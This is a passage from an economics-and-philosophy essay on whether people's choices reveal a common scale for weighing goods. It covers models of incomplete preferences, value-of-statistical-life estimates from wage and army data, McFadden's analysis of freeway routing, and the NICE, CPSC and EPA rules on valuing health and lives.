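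Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Gul and Pesendorfer can answer that economics, unlike archaeology, needs nothing beyond its evidence, which is people's choices. That may be true when an economist forecasts car sales under familiar conditions, but it is much less plausible when conditions change. If someone reverses the pile of files, the employer who seemed to prefer candidate A will take candidate B, and only an economist who knew how he chose would have predicted the switch.

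The defence also fails when economists give advice about people's welfare. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who, because of some fault in how he chooses, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His behaviour fits a utility function perfectly, but a government that used that function to judge what was good for him would make him miserable.

The claim that people choose "as if" they were maximising a fitted function is often enough to justify using that function for forecasting. It does not support the argument from choice, which concludes that people *already* weigh different goods on one scale. An economist who relies on "as if" makes no claim about what is in people's heads, and so cannot also offer the fitted function as evidence that they have such a scale.

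### Models that leave options unranked

Economists can also describe people who do not rank all their options. Robert Aumann began this work with *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which builds a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without assuming that people can rank every pair of options. He thought that assumption the most questionable of their axioms. In his theory, if a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number. But a utility function that fits all her preferences may also give different numbers to two options that she does not rank.

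Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this loss of information by using a set of utility functions instead of one. A person prefers one gamble to another only if no function in the set gives it a lower expected utility and at least one gives it a higher one. If each gamble has the higher expected utility under at least one function, she does not rank the pair. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that any preferences that satisfy the usual axioms except completeness can be represented this way, given a technical condition on the prizes. With a single function, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

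Some methods for making decisions by several criteria leave pairs unranked without using utilities. In a simple one that Cailloux and Destercke describe, an option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by 2 points or more on any of them. Suppose one option scores 0, 0 and 2, and another scores 1, 1 and 0. The second wins on two criteria but falls 2 points short on the third, and the first wins on only one, so the method ranks neither above the other.

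Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or indecisive. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain that under this method a person is indifferent between two options only if she treats them alike when comparing each with any third option.

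Suppose an observer could watch a woman face the choice between law and music many times. Sometimes she picks law and sometimes music. Then someone adds a third option, the same musical career with $10 more pay. Now she picks either law or the better-paid musical career, and never the original one. This violates the weak axiom in the form that applies to people who may choose differently on different occasions. She has picked music when law was available, and she sometimes picks law from the larger menu, so the axiom requires her to sometimes pick the original musical career from that menu too. Eliaz and Ok's weaker version requires a person to sometimes pick an option from a menu only if, for each option she does pick from that menu, she has elsewhere picked the first option when the other was available. The woman never picks the original musical career when the better-paid one is available,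 so she satisfies the weaker axiom and counts as undecided between law and music, not indifferent.

### An agency with one rate or two

An ordinary record of choices may settle little. For example, an agency might accept a safety programme that costs $5 million per life saved and reject an otherwise identical one that costs $12 million.

The agency may have a single exchange rate and accept any programme that costs less than that rate per life saved. If so, its record is consistent with any rate from $5 million to $12 million.

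But the agency may have two rates, $4 million and $15 million per life, perhaps because its officials accept two sets of arguments about the value of safety and cannot choose between them. Dubra and colleagues would represent this with two utility functions, 4 × lives − cost and 15 × lives − cost, with costs in millions of dollars. The agency prefers a programme to doing nothing when both functions are positive, which happens when the programme costs less than $4 million per life. Above $15 million per life both are negative, and it prefers to do nothing. Between those figures one is positive and the other negative, so the agency has no preference and picks freely. Both of the programmes it considered fall in that range, so its record fits this account just as well.

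Suppose instead that the agency had accepted the programme at $12 million per life and rejected the one at $5 million. A single rate would have to be at least $12 million and at most $5 million, which is impossible. The agency with two rates could still have made both decisions.

| What the agency does | One rate | Two rates ($4 million and $15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at $5 million, rejects at $12 million | Fits any rate from $5 million to $12 million | Fits |
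| Rejects at $5 million, accepts at $12 million | Fits no rate | Fits |
| Rejects at $3 million | Fits any rate up to $3 million | Does not fit |
| Accepts at $16 million | Fits any rate from $16 million | Does not fit |

The range from $5 million to $12 million reflects the observer's ignorance about an agency with one rate, and seeing more of that agency's decisions would narrow it. More observations would not narrow the range from $4 million to $15 million, because that range is part of the agency's own values.

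The two-rate model fits both records, but this is weak evidence for it because the model rules out so little. With rates far enough apart, it would fit almost any record, much as any purchase is consistent with a shopper being indifferent between all baskets. The reversed record may also have arisen because the agency changed its rate between the two decisions or made a mistake.

A long record is more informative. Suppose an agency with two rates considers ten programmes at ten different costs between $4 million and $15 million per life, and decides on each by tossing a coin. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible records fit a single rate, so the agency would appear to have a single rate about 1 percent of the time. An observer who sees ten decisions fit one rate can therefore be fairly sure that the agency was not tossing coins. But the agency may still have had no preference for or against programmes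 in that range and have followed a fixed cut-off, like the worker who kept to her union's tariff.

### Data that would separate the models

Economists therefore look for evidence that ordinary records lack, such as repeated choices. An agency with one rate should give the same answer each time it considers the same programme, unless the cost equals that rate exactly, but an agency with two rates may give different answers whenever the cost falls between them. A person takes only one option at a time, so nobody can see all the options she would be willing to choose. In *Inferential Choice Theory*, Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) propose inferring them from how often she picks each one. An option counts as one of her choices if she picks it at least a certain fraction as often as her most frequent pick, and the analyst sets that fraction. They applied this method to experiments by the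 psychologist Amos Tversky, in which eight people faced the same menus 20 or 30 times. About 40 percent of those people broke the weak axiom for some values of the fraction.

Varying answers are not enough to show that a person hasn't ranked the options. Ok and Tserenjigmid list indifference, indecision and a wish to experiment as possible causes, and add that people may make mistakes or change their tastes. They also prove that a standard model, in which a person has one utility scale but makes random errors, produces choices that fit incomplete preferences too.

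Combining repeated choices with small improvements gives a sharper test. Suppose the agency accepts a programme that costs $8 million per life saved about half the time, and accepts another that costs $7.9 million equally often. But when officials can fund only one of the two, they always choose the cheaper. An agency that ranked every option would have to be indifferent between each programme and doing nothing, and so between the two programmes, but this agency's choices show that it prefers the cheaper one.

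This reasoning assumes that indifference carries over from one pair to the next. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which tests of this kind reveal incomplete preferences. Indifference may fail to carry over if people have one scale but cannot detect small differences on it, just as they may be unable to tell which of two similar weights is heavier. An observer can check for this by improving the option further. If the agency can detect a saving of $0.1 million per life, and can detect differences equally well in every comparison, two such savings should settle whether to fund the programme at all. If it still wavers at $6 million, it does not have a single scale with a fixed limit of detection. A defender of the single scale can reasonably reply that comparing two similar programmes is easier than comparing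 lives with money, so errors are larger in the harder comparison. Choices between two options may never refute this reply.

Letting people decline to choose provides a third kind of evidence. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume the preferences are complete. Offering someone the chance to postpone a decision for a small fee can show whether she is indifferent or undecided. If she is indifferent, she has no reason to pay, but if she cannot rank the options, she may pay for more time. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes a model of a person who chooses when one option is best and otherwise defers. Her choices are consistent whenever she makes one, so an observer who didn't record the deferrals would see no sign that her preferences were incomplete.

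People may also decline because they find neither option good enough or expect to learn something useful by waiting. An experimenter can reduce both problems by offering only options that are clearly better than nothing and by making sure no new information will arrive before the final decision.

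## The value of a statistical life

Economists have studied the trade between money and the risk of death more closely than any other trade that the argument from choice relies on. They have published thousands of estimates of the exchange rate it implies, called the value of a statistical life (VSL). Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) write in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* that workers' decisions about dangerous jobs "reveal" this value. If that is literally true, people have an exchange rate between money and risk before any economist calculates one.

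### From lost earnings to small risks

Early attempts to put a money value on a life mostly added up the earnings that a death would cost. Patokos (2010), in *Lives in the hands of economists*, points out that this method gives retired people a negative value. Other early figures came from the costs of building dams and aircraft, or from the judgement of politicians and generals.

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested starting instead from how ordinary people react to the risks of everyday life (Conversable Economist, *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept*, 2014). A family can decide whether a smoke alarm is worth its cost without deciding what anyone's life is worth. Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of pricing lives, but Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, judges that he only made them worse.

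The US Department of Transportation now uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For one person, a cut of 1 in 10,000 in the risk of death is therefore worth:

$14,200,000 × 1/10,000 = $1,420

If a road improvement cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, on average one fewer driver dies, and the benefit is 10,000 × $1,420, or $14.2 million, though nobody has offered that amount for a particular life. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) attributes the increase to changes in prices and real incomes, so the increase does not reflect new evidence about how people choose.

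### Estimating the rate from wages

Most estimates from actual choices follow the method of *The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976), which starts from Adam Smith's idea that employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs. Making a job safer costs the employer money, and workers dislike risk, so in a competitive market wages should rise with danger. Each worker then picks the job at which a little more risk would no longer be worth the extra pay, so the rate at which she is willing to trade safety for pay equals the market rate.

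To find the market's rate, economists fit an equation to data on many workers. Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, gives its usual form, which in words is:

wage = b₁ + b₂ × (the worker's characteristics) + b₃ × (other features of the job) + b₄ × (risk of death) + b₅ × (risk of injury) + error

The number b₄ is the extra pay that goes with extra risk of death when everything else in the equation stays the same. If the wage and the risk are both yearly, b₄ is the VSL.

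Thaler and Rosen had survey data on 907 men and took the death rates for their 37 occupations from insurance records. In their first equation, an added yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000 went with $3.52 more in weekly pay. Over a working year of 50 weeks that is $176, which implies a VSL of $176,000 in dollars of the time. This estimate was very imprecise, with a standard error of about $105,000. Other versions of the equation gave figures from $136,000 to $260,000, and they settled on about $200,000, give or take $60,000.

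Before any adjustment, the men in riskier jobs earned less. Well-educated people tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid, so Thaler and Rosen had to hold education constant to find any premium for risk. They also held constant age, race, family size, region, union membership, industry and broad type of occupation. Leaving out an important factor can distort the result. If dangerous jobs are also dirty and exhausting, the estimated premium for risk will include pay for those conditions, and the VSL will be too high. The VSL will be too low if capable workers get both safer jobs and higher wages because of some talent that the data do not record.

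The risk data can also be misleading. According to the insurance records, elevator operators had 188 extra deaths a year per 100,000 workers, while firemen had 44. These records probably reflect the health of the men who took each job as well as the dangers of the work, since running an elevator was surely not four times as dangerous as fighting fires.

### How much the estimates vary

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recently combined 2,449 estimates from 156 studies published since 2009. Its *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* gives an average of $7.2 million for the United States and $0.9 million for low- and middle-income countries, in 2022 dollars. It also mentions a survey in China that researchers repeated after 11 years, finding that the VSL had grown 25-fold. Rising incomes may explain much of this. Death had surely not become 25 times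 worse for people in China, so a good part of the change must lie in how much money mattered to them.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. In OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, the newer estimates from actual choices have a mean of $6.5 million and a standard deviation of $7.8 million, and about 2.5 percent of estimates in the full dataset are zero or negative. Banzhaf (2021), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, combined six earlier meta-analyses and estimated $7.0 million, with a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million.

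These averages may also be too high. Economists expect people to want extra pay for danger, so a researcher who finds a negative VSL may suspect a mistake and not publish it. *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, 2012) estimates that correcting for this kind of selection would cut the average from wage studies by 70 to 80 percent, which would reduce $7 million to between $1.4 million and $2.1 million. Viscusi replies in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* that the problem is much smaller in studies that use a newer census of fatal accidents at work, where he found no statistically significant bias. The OECD makes no correction, for two reasons. It has reasonable doubts about the statistical methods, and it argues that no existing guidance recommends a correction, but the lack of guidance has no bearing on whether the figures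 are too high.

A better approach is to study cases where risk changes for reasons unconnected with the workers or their jobs. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) cites two American examples. Lee and Taylor used the random selection of some workplaces for federal safety inspections, and estimated a VSL of $8.5 million to $10.6 million. Rohlfs and colleagues used changes in the rules on car air bags, and got median values of $10.6 million to $13.0 million. Neither result suggests that the usual figures are several times too high.

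Greenberg and colleagues' own study suggests the opposite. It followed about 430,000 American soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist after first terms that ended between 2002 and 2010. The Army's re-enlistment bonuses varied widely by occupation and date, and soldiers could not negotiate them. Risks also varied. For infantrymen, expected deaths over four years rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007. An extra $1,000 raised the chance that a soldier would re-enlist by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death lowered it by 0.26 percentage points. A bonus of about $565 would therefore offset each added 1 in 1,000 risk, which implies a VSL of roughly $565,000. Across many versions of the analysis, the VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000, about a tenth of the usual American estimate.

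The figure is probably low partly because people who mind danger less are more willing to join an army. Greenberg and colleagues found similar sorting within the Army, where men in combat occupations had much lower rates than other male soldiers facing the same risk. But a soldier may also stay because his friends are staying, which would make him respond less to danger even if he didn't set a low price on his life.

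### Whether dangerous work pays more

All wage studies assume that workers get extra pay for extra risk. The economists Peter Dorman and Paul Hagstrom found that the estimated premium depends heavily on which other factors the equation holds constant. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, Gelman (2026) says that Dorman's work convinced him there is no good evidence for the premium.

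In one version of their equation, Thaler and Rosen let the pay premium for risk differ between groups of workers. For a married white man of 42 in a union, their coefficients imply about $310 more a year for an added risk of 1 in 1,000. For the same man outside a union, they imply about $94 less. Both figures are imprecise, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the premium reveals how each man values his life. If it did, the man outside the union would have given up pay to be in more danger. More probably he had no better offer, or did not know the risk.

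Readers who replied to Gelman cited newer studies, including work on safety inspections, as good evidence that dangerous work does pay more. One also quoted the journal of William Brewer, who visited the mercury mines at New Idria in California in the early 1860s. Men there earned twenty dollars a day for cleaning the condensers, and many ruined their health in three or four days. Employers would probably have to pay extra for a danger that obvious. But another reader noted that many people in dangerous jobs cope by refusing to think about the danger, which would lower the pay they demand.

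Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of study. The inspection study and the army study are good evidence that risk can affect pay and job choices. Dorman's criticism applies to the older practice of comparing workers in very different occupations and assuming that the equation removes every other difference. Even a well-established premium for risk would only be a price, though, and workers who need a job often have to accept the price they are offered.

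Viscusi's defence of the VSL doesn't depend on a common scale, because a regulator can use an average rate for trading money against risk even if no individual has any such rate. In *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he recalls introducing the method into American regulation in 1982, when it replaced estimates based on lost earnings and medical costs. He argues that those estimates were far below what people will pay for safety. He adds that the VSL lets the preferences of the people affected guide policy, and that when a policy affects everyone, an average rate gives the same total benefit as separate rates for each group. This is a strong case for preferring the VSL to lost earnings.

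### Whose rate is it?

Grüne-Yanoff doubts that the fitted curve describes anyone's preferences. A wage study usually records only one job for each worker. Suppose Anna earns $40,000 in a job with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and Ben earns $41,000 in a job with a risk of 2 in 10,000. A line through the two jobs implies a VSL of $10 million, because the wage rises by $1,000 for an added risk of 1 in 10,000. Yet Anna and Ben might each accept that added risk for $200, which would imply a VSL of $2 million. Ben's employer may pay more because it makes more money, and Anna may not work there because it has no vacancy for someone with her skills.

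Thaler and Rosen's theory implies that if Anna could have had Ben's job and would have accepted its risk for $200, she would have taken it for the extra $1,000. But this holds only if workers can choose freely among jobs all along the curve. The less freely they can choose, the more the curve reflects what employers offer rather than what workers want. Wage studies therefore support conclusion (a), that an exchange rate describes choices, for a labour market but not necessarily for any of the people in it.

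Grüne-Yanoff also raises, but does not press, a doubt about whether the VSL measures welfare. Some sons become miners because their fathers were miners, and they may ignore their own dislike of the risk. He thinks a government may still respect such choices, since its job is to give people what they want rather than what is best for them. That seems a fair answer about policy. The example is a stronger objection to the argument from choice, because a son who becomes a miner out of family loyalty may never have weighed the wage against the danger.

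The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* that any one action is open to countless explanations. Someone may buy a safer car for its image, or buy a dangerous product while believing it is safe.

Grüne-Yanoff considers the possibility, which he credits to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that people choose erratically among risks because they cannot measure risk against other goods. He replies that this must be rare, since our species would not have survived without a decent way of evaluating risky options. But to survive, people need to recognise that some options are much too dangerous, which they can do without having a rate for trading wages against a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

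### From small risks to certain death

Patokos describes an argument against calling life priceless. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If death were infinitely bad, any chance of it would make a gamble infinitely bad, and no rational person would ride a roller coaster. Sensible people do ride them, so death must be only finitely bad. This argument counts against giving safety absolute priority. But people might ride roller coasters because they ignore very small risks, and even if death is finitely bad, its badness need not have a price in money.

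Wolff uses Russian roulette to show that a fixed price per unit of risk becomes implausible as the risk grows. Suppose someone would play once for £1 if the gun had two million chambers and one bullet. At a constant rate, they should also play for £100,000 with twenty chambers and for £1 million with two. Many people would refuse to play with two chambers at any price, and Wolff sees nothing irrational in that.

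The soldiers' choices also suggest a varying rate. For men in combat occupations, Greenberg and colleagues estimated a VSL of $180,000 at a four-year risk of 1 in 1,000, $370,000 at 8 in 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 in 1,000.

The philosopher and economist John Broome offers a simple explanation for such results in *How to value a person's life* (2022). He argues that a risk of death is bad in proportion to its probability, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 is a ten-thousandth as bad as death. The money needed to compensate someone does not rise in proportion to the risk, because money is worth much less to her if she will not be alive to spend it. Each dollar therefore becomes less valuable to her as the risk grows, and Broome compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length.

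Suppose a woman scores death at 0, her present life at 80 and the best life that money could buy at just under 100. Money is worthless to her if she dies. With an extra sum *c*, her life scores 80 + 20 × c/(c + $2.5 million). She accepts a risk of death in exchange for *c* if her chance of surviving, multiplied by the score of the richer life, is at least 80.

| Added risk of death | Smallest sum she accepts | Sum divided by risk |
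|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | about $105,000 | $10.5 million |
| 1 in 10 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 15 in 100 | $6 million | $40 million |
| 1 in 5 or more | none is enough | no rate |

For example, $2 million would raise her life's score to about 88.9, and nine tenths of 88.9 is 80. At a risk of 1 in 5, she would need a score of 100 to get back to 80, and no amount of money would raise her score that high.

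This woman measures everything on one scale, yet she has no fixed price for risk and refuses every offer once the risk exceeds a certain level. So Wolff's case does not refute a common scale, and people who say that no money could make them accept certain death may still have one. But accepting $1,000 for the smallest risk doesn't show that she has one, because someone without a common scale could accept the same sum. To support conclusion (c), that people measure goods in a common unit, economists would need evidence about the scores, but when they calculate a VSL they observe only the money and the risk.

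Broome himself thinks that lives can be measured against other goods. He would count years of life, adjusted for how well they go, and use what people pay for safety as information, corrected for the fact that money is worth more to some people than to others. He objects to simply adding up the sums that people would pay or accept. As Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941, such a total can come out in favour of moving from one situation to another and also in favour of moving back. The VSL is therefore a poor unit even for someone who defends a common scale.

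Wolff notes that parents may pay more to protect their children than to protect themselves from the same risk, partly because they are responsible for their children. The higher rate for the child would then measure a duty as well as the badness of death. The daughter in Elizabeth Anderson's example might similarly act on what she owes her mother.

### Paying for safety and accepting danger

A person may pay at most $400 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death but demand at least $1,600 to take it on. The first sum implies a VSL of $4 million and the second $16 million. In Wolff's example, people who have just bought tickets to a World Cup final often would not sell them for the highest price they had been willing to pay. The OECD notes that people in studies of risk also often demand more than they would pay. It adds that wage studies measure what people accept for more danger, while surveys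 usually measure what they would pay for more safety, but it does not correct for the difference.

Economists have several explanations for such gaps. One is that people's budgets limit what they can pay but not what they can demand. This matters for large risks but could hardly explain a gap between $400 and $1,600 for someone with an ordinary income. Another is that people dislike losing safety more than they like gaining it. People may also answer surveys as if they were bargaining, naming a low price when they buy and a high one when they sell. Wolff adds that some may be making up numbers, since no money changes hands.

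Incomplete preferences would produce the same gap. Suppose a worker, like the agency that could not choose between two rates, has rates of $4 million and $16 million per statistical life. She will pay up to $400 to remove the risk and will take it on for $1,600 or more, because those trades are worthwhile at both rates. Between those sums she does not rank the options. An observer will see the gap if she stays where she is in such cases, but not if she tosses a coin.

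If this explanation is right, conclusion (b), that people rank the options, fails for offers inside the gap. If the worker just dislikes losses, she may rank every offer, but her ranking will depend on which job she has now. Researchers could test which explanation is right by offering two jobs at once to someone who has neither. A person who just dislikes losses would have no safe job to lose, so she should switch her choice at a single sum. An undecided person should still waver over a range of sums, and an extra $50 should often fail to settle her choice.

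Some survey methods remove the gap by arithmetic. Wolff describes a method in which Michael Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to avoid a non-fatal road accident and how much compensation would make up for having one. They combined the two answers into a single sum, then asked how large a risk of death would be as bad as the accident. This gives each person a definite VSL. But if someone is undecided between two sums, she has no more reason to accept the combined figure than any other number between them.

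The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay may disappear in the labour market. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay*, report that the two sums are the same when economists estimate the VSL from jobs and wages. This is evidence against a large gap, but it is weaker than it looks, because workers who move to safer jobs and those who move to more dangerous ones may all face the same market price for risk. House buyers and sellers also trade at one price, though many owners would refuse to sell for more than they would ever have paid. Workers who could not decide and stayed in their jobs do not appear as trades.

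## Exchange rates implied by public budgets and rules

Public decisions look like better evidence for the argument from choice than wages do. A worker has to take the wage that employers offer, but a government can usually choose how much to spend on safety. It also decides many similar cases, often publishes its figures, and sometimes announces a rate in advance.

When programmes differ only in cost and lives saved, an agency's decisions put limits on how much it will spend to save a life. For the agency that accepted $5 million per life and rejected $12 million, the limit lies between those two figures. But most projects have other effects too. A new road saves drivers time, makes noise and destroys homes, so an observer has to work out several rates at once.

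### California's freeways

The economist Daniel McFadden developed a method for doing this. In 1965, according to the economics website Econlib, one of his graduate students at Berkeley asked for help with thesis data on where California's highway department had put its freeways. The standard statistical tools suited goods such as sugar, which people buy in varying amounts, but the department had to pick one route from a short list. McFadden published his theory in 1975 as *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* and the evidence under the same title a year later (McFadden 1976).

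His method, which economists now call conditional logit, has four steps:

1. Give each possible route a score V, which adds up its features (cost, homes destroyed, hours saved and so on), each multiplied by a weight.
2. Assume that routes with higher scores are more likely to win, but not certain to. The chance of choosing route *i* is exp(V*ᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the routes on the list.
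3. Find the weights that make the department's actual decisions most probable.
4. Divide one weight by another to get the implied exchange rate between those two features.

In an example with invented numbers, the fitted score falls by 0.2 for each $1 million of cost and by 0.01 for each home destroyed. Since 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, destroying a home counts as much as spending $0.05 million, or $50,000. Route A costs $30 million and destroys 400 homes, so it scores −10. Route B costs $40 million and destroys 100 homes, so it scores −9, and the formula gives it a 73 percent chance of being chosen.

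If both weights were a tenth as large, the implied exchange rate would still be $50,000 per home, but the chance of choosing route B would fall to about 52 percent, so the department would be choosing almost at random. The rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the fitted rule predicts the decisions.

McFadden applied the method to the California Division of Highways. He tested how much weight it gave to indirect benefits and costs, whether political factors influenced the routes, and how it compared benefits with costs. The last question matters because two officials can agree on the value of everything and still choose differently. If one route costs $10 million and brings benefits of $30 million, while another costs $40 million and brings $70 million, the first has the higher ratio of benefits to costs and the second has the larger surplus. If the Division chose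 the first route for its higher ratio, an observer who assumed it wanted the largest surplus might wrongly conclude that it disliked something about the second.

Benefit-cost ratios partly explained the Division's choices. McFadden claimed only that an organisation behaves "as if it were following this decision rule", much as Milton Friedman said of his billiard player. This is conclusion (a), that an exchange rate describes the choices. The method cannot establish more because it uses only the outcomes of decisions.

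### What the planners wanted

*The Road to Humanomics* (Carret, 2026) draws on historians' studies of highway planners' stated aims. It argues that the people who put highways through American cities after the war are poorly described as maximising society's net benefits. Many wanted orderly, modern cities, a vision that often overlapped with racist views about who should live there. In 1947 Thomas MacDonald, who directed the Federal Bureau of Public Roads, defended urban expressways partly because they would pass through "blighted" districts, where he thought most of the buildings should come down anyway.

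MacDonald counted some demolition as a benefit. A study of routes could find the same small weight on destroying a home whether all the officials cared little about homes or some cared a great deal while others were glad to see the buildings go.

The exchange rate also depends on whose money the observer counts. After 1956, as Carret notes, the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways and the states paid the rest. In the invented example, route B costs $10 million more than route A and spares 300 homes, but on an interstate the state would pay only $1 million of the difference. If an official would spend up to $5,000 of the state's money to spare a home, an observer who counted the total cost would see the official as seeming to value sparing that home at $50,000.

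This evidence concerns highway planners across the country and does not refute McFadden's claim about the Division's behaviour. But it is a good reason not to treat weights fitted to such decisions as anyone's opinion of what a home is worth.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared 587 measures, across many agencies and private bodies, that reduce the risk of early death in the United States. They collected published economic analyses, revised the figures where necessary to make them comparable, and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

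| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 147 years through medicine.

Some people will conclude from the spread that Americans have no common rate for trading money against years of life. Others will say that Americans have one but their institutions apply it badly, perhaps because agencies work under different laws and rarely compare results. Researchers who call the spread inefficient lean towards the second view, since paying more for a year of life in one place than in another is wasteful only if the two years are worth the same.

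The spread is weaker evidence for either view than it looks. The figures come from economic analyses, which may include measures that never went into effect. Even adopted measures with very different costs can fit a single rate, since an agency willing to pay $3 million per year of life would adopt one programme at $19,000 and another at $2.8 million. Controls on toxic substances also prevent non-fatal illnesses and protect wildlife. If a rule costs $100 million and saves 50 years of life, dividing cost by years gives $2 million per year. If $80 million of the cost is a fair price for the rule's other benefits, the remaining $20 million comes to only $400,000 per year.

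A later project by Tengs, John Graham and others at Harvard came closer to actual spending, with data on the yearly costs and effects of 185 measures. In one example, summarized by the think tank NCPA, controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved.

The best evidence that institutions apply their values badly is their failure to adopt measures that save money as well as lives. Anyone who values life at all should want these measures, so an institution that leaves one undone has probably overlooked it or met some practical obstacle. For expensive measures, a sensible test would be to show officials what each one costs per year of life saved. If they have a common rate and have misapplied it, they should want to move money to the cheaper measures. If they defend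 the difference, they probably do not value every year of life at the same rate.

### England's published threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for England's health service, already compares health gains with costs in public. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or healthy years of life, and divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. A drug that costs £13,200 more than current care and adds 0.4 QALYs therefore costs £33,000 per QALY gained.

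DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how NICE used its old range of £20,000 to £30,000. NICE could recommend a treatment below £20,000 for routine use. Within the range, it also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. It did not count a treatment above £30,000 as cost-effective. NICE announced on 1 December 2025 that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2025), and confirmed in April 2026 that the change had taken effect (NICE, 2026). The drug at £33,000 now falls inside the range. NICE already recommends about 70 medicines a year, 91 percent of those it evaluates, and expects the change to add three to five.

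NICE uses different rates for different kinds of treatment. It accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, explaining that medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and test. It can also accept a higher rate for some treatments that cure a disease or reduce inequalities in health. NICE publishes and defends these differences, so they cannot be oversights. Someone who believes in a single scale can reply that the extra money also buys other goods, such as fairness or future research. That may be right, but then the standard range leaves out part of what NICE is willing to pay for.

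NICE does not set the standard range itself and could not apply the new one until the health secretary directed it to. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. The government said it wanted to improve conditions for drug companies in Britain. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, the change came with a trade deal and could raise the health service's spending on new medicines by 25 percent.

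No government had changed the core range since NICE began work 26 years earlier. Prices rose over that time, so £30,000 bought less. If the range had measured how much the British valued health, their valuation would have to have fallen for years and then jumped in April 2026. A more natural explanation is that ministers kept a useful rule unchanged until drug prices became part of a trade negotiation.

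Ordinary people influence the calculation in one way. Researchers ask thousands of them how good different states of health would be, and NICE uses the answers to work out how many QALYs a treatment brings. But these answers are only about health, and ministers decide how many pounds to pay for each QALY.

### The value of a child's life

In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the value of a statistical life for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. PRIA's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), a summary of the official notice, reports that the commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

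A hypothetical safety standard for cots would cost $100 million and prevent five deaths of small children. At $26 million per death prevented, the benefit is $130 million, so the standard is worth its cost. At $13 million, the benefit is $65 million, and the same standard would not be worth its cost.

The Commission gave legal and practical reasons for its decision: courts might strike down rules based on the doubled value, other federal agencies used a single value, and the doubled value could displace rules protecting the elderly. The last reason involves a view about fairness between age groups, but the other two would apply even if every parent in the country would pay twice as much to protect a child as to protect an adult. The Commission's rate therefore depends partly on what its lawyers expect judges to accept.

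### Leaving health out of the sum

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026, when it announced alongside a new rule on combustion turbines that it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". EPA did not say that the benefits were worth nothing, and it said it would keep measuring the emissions and return to money values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

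When the EPA tightened the national limit for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion.

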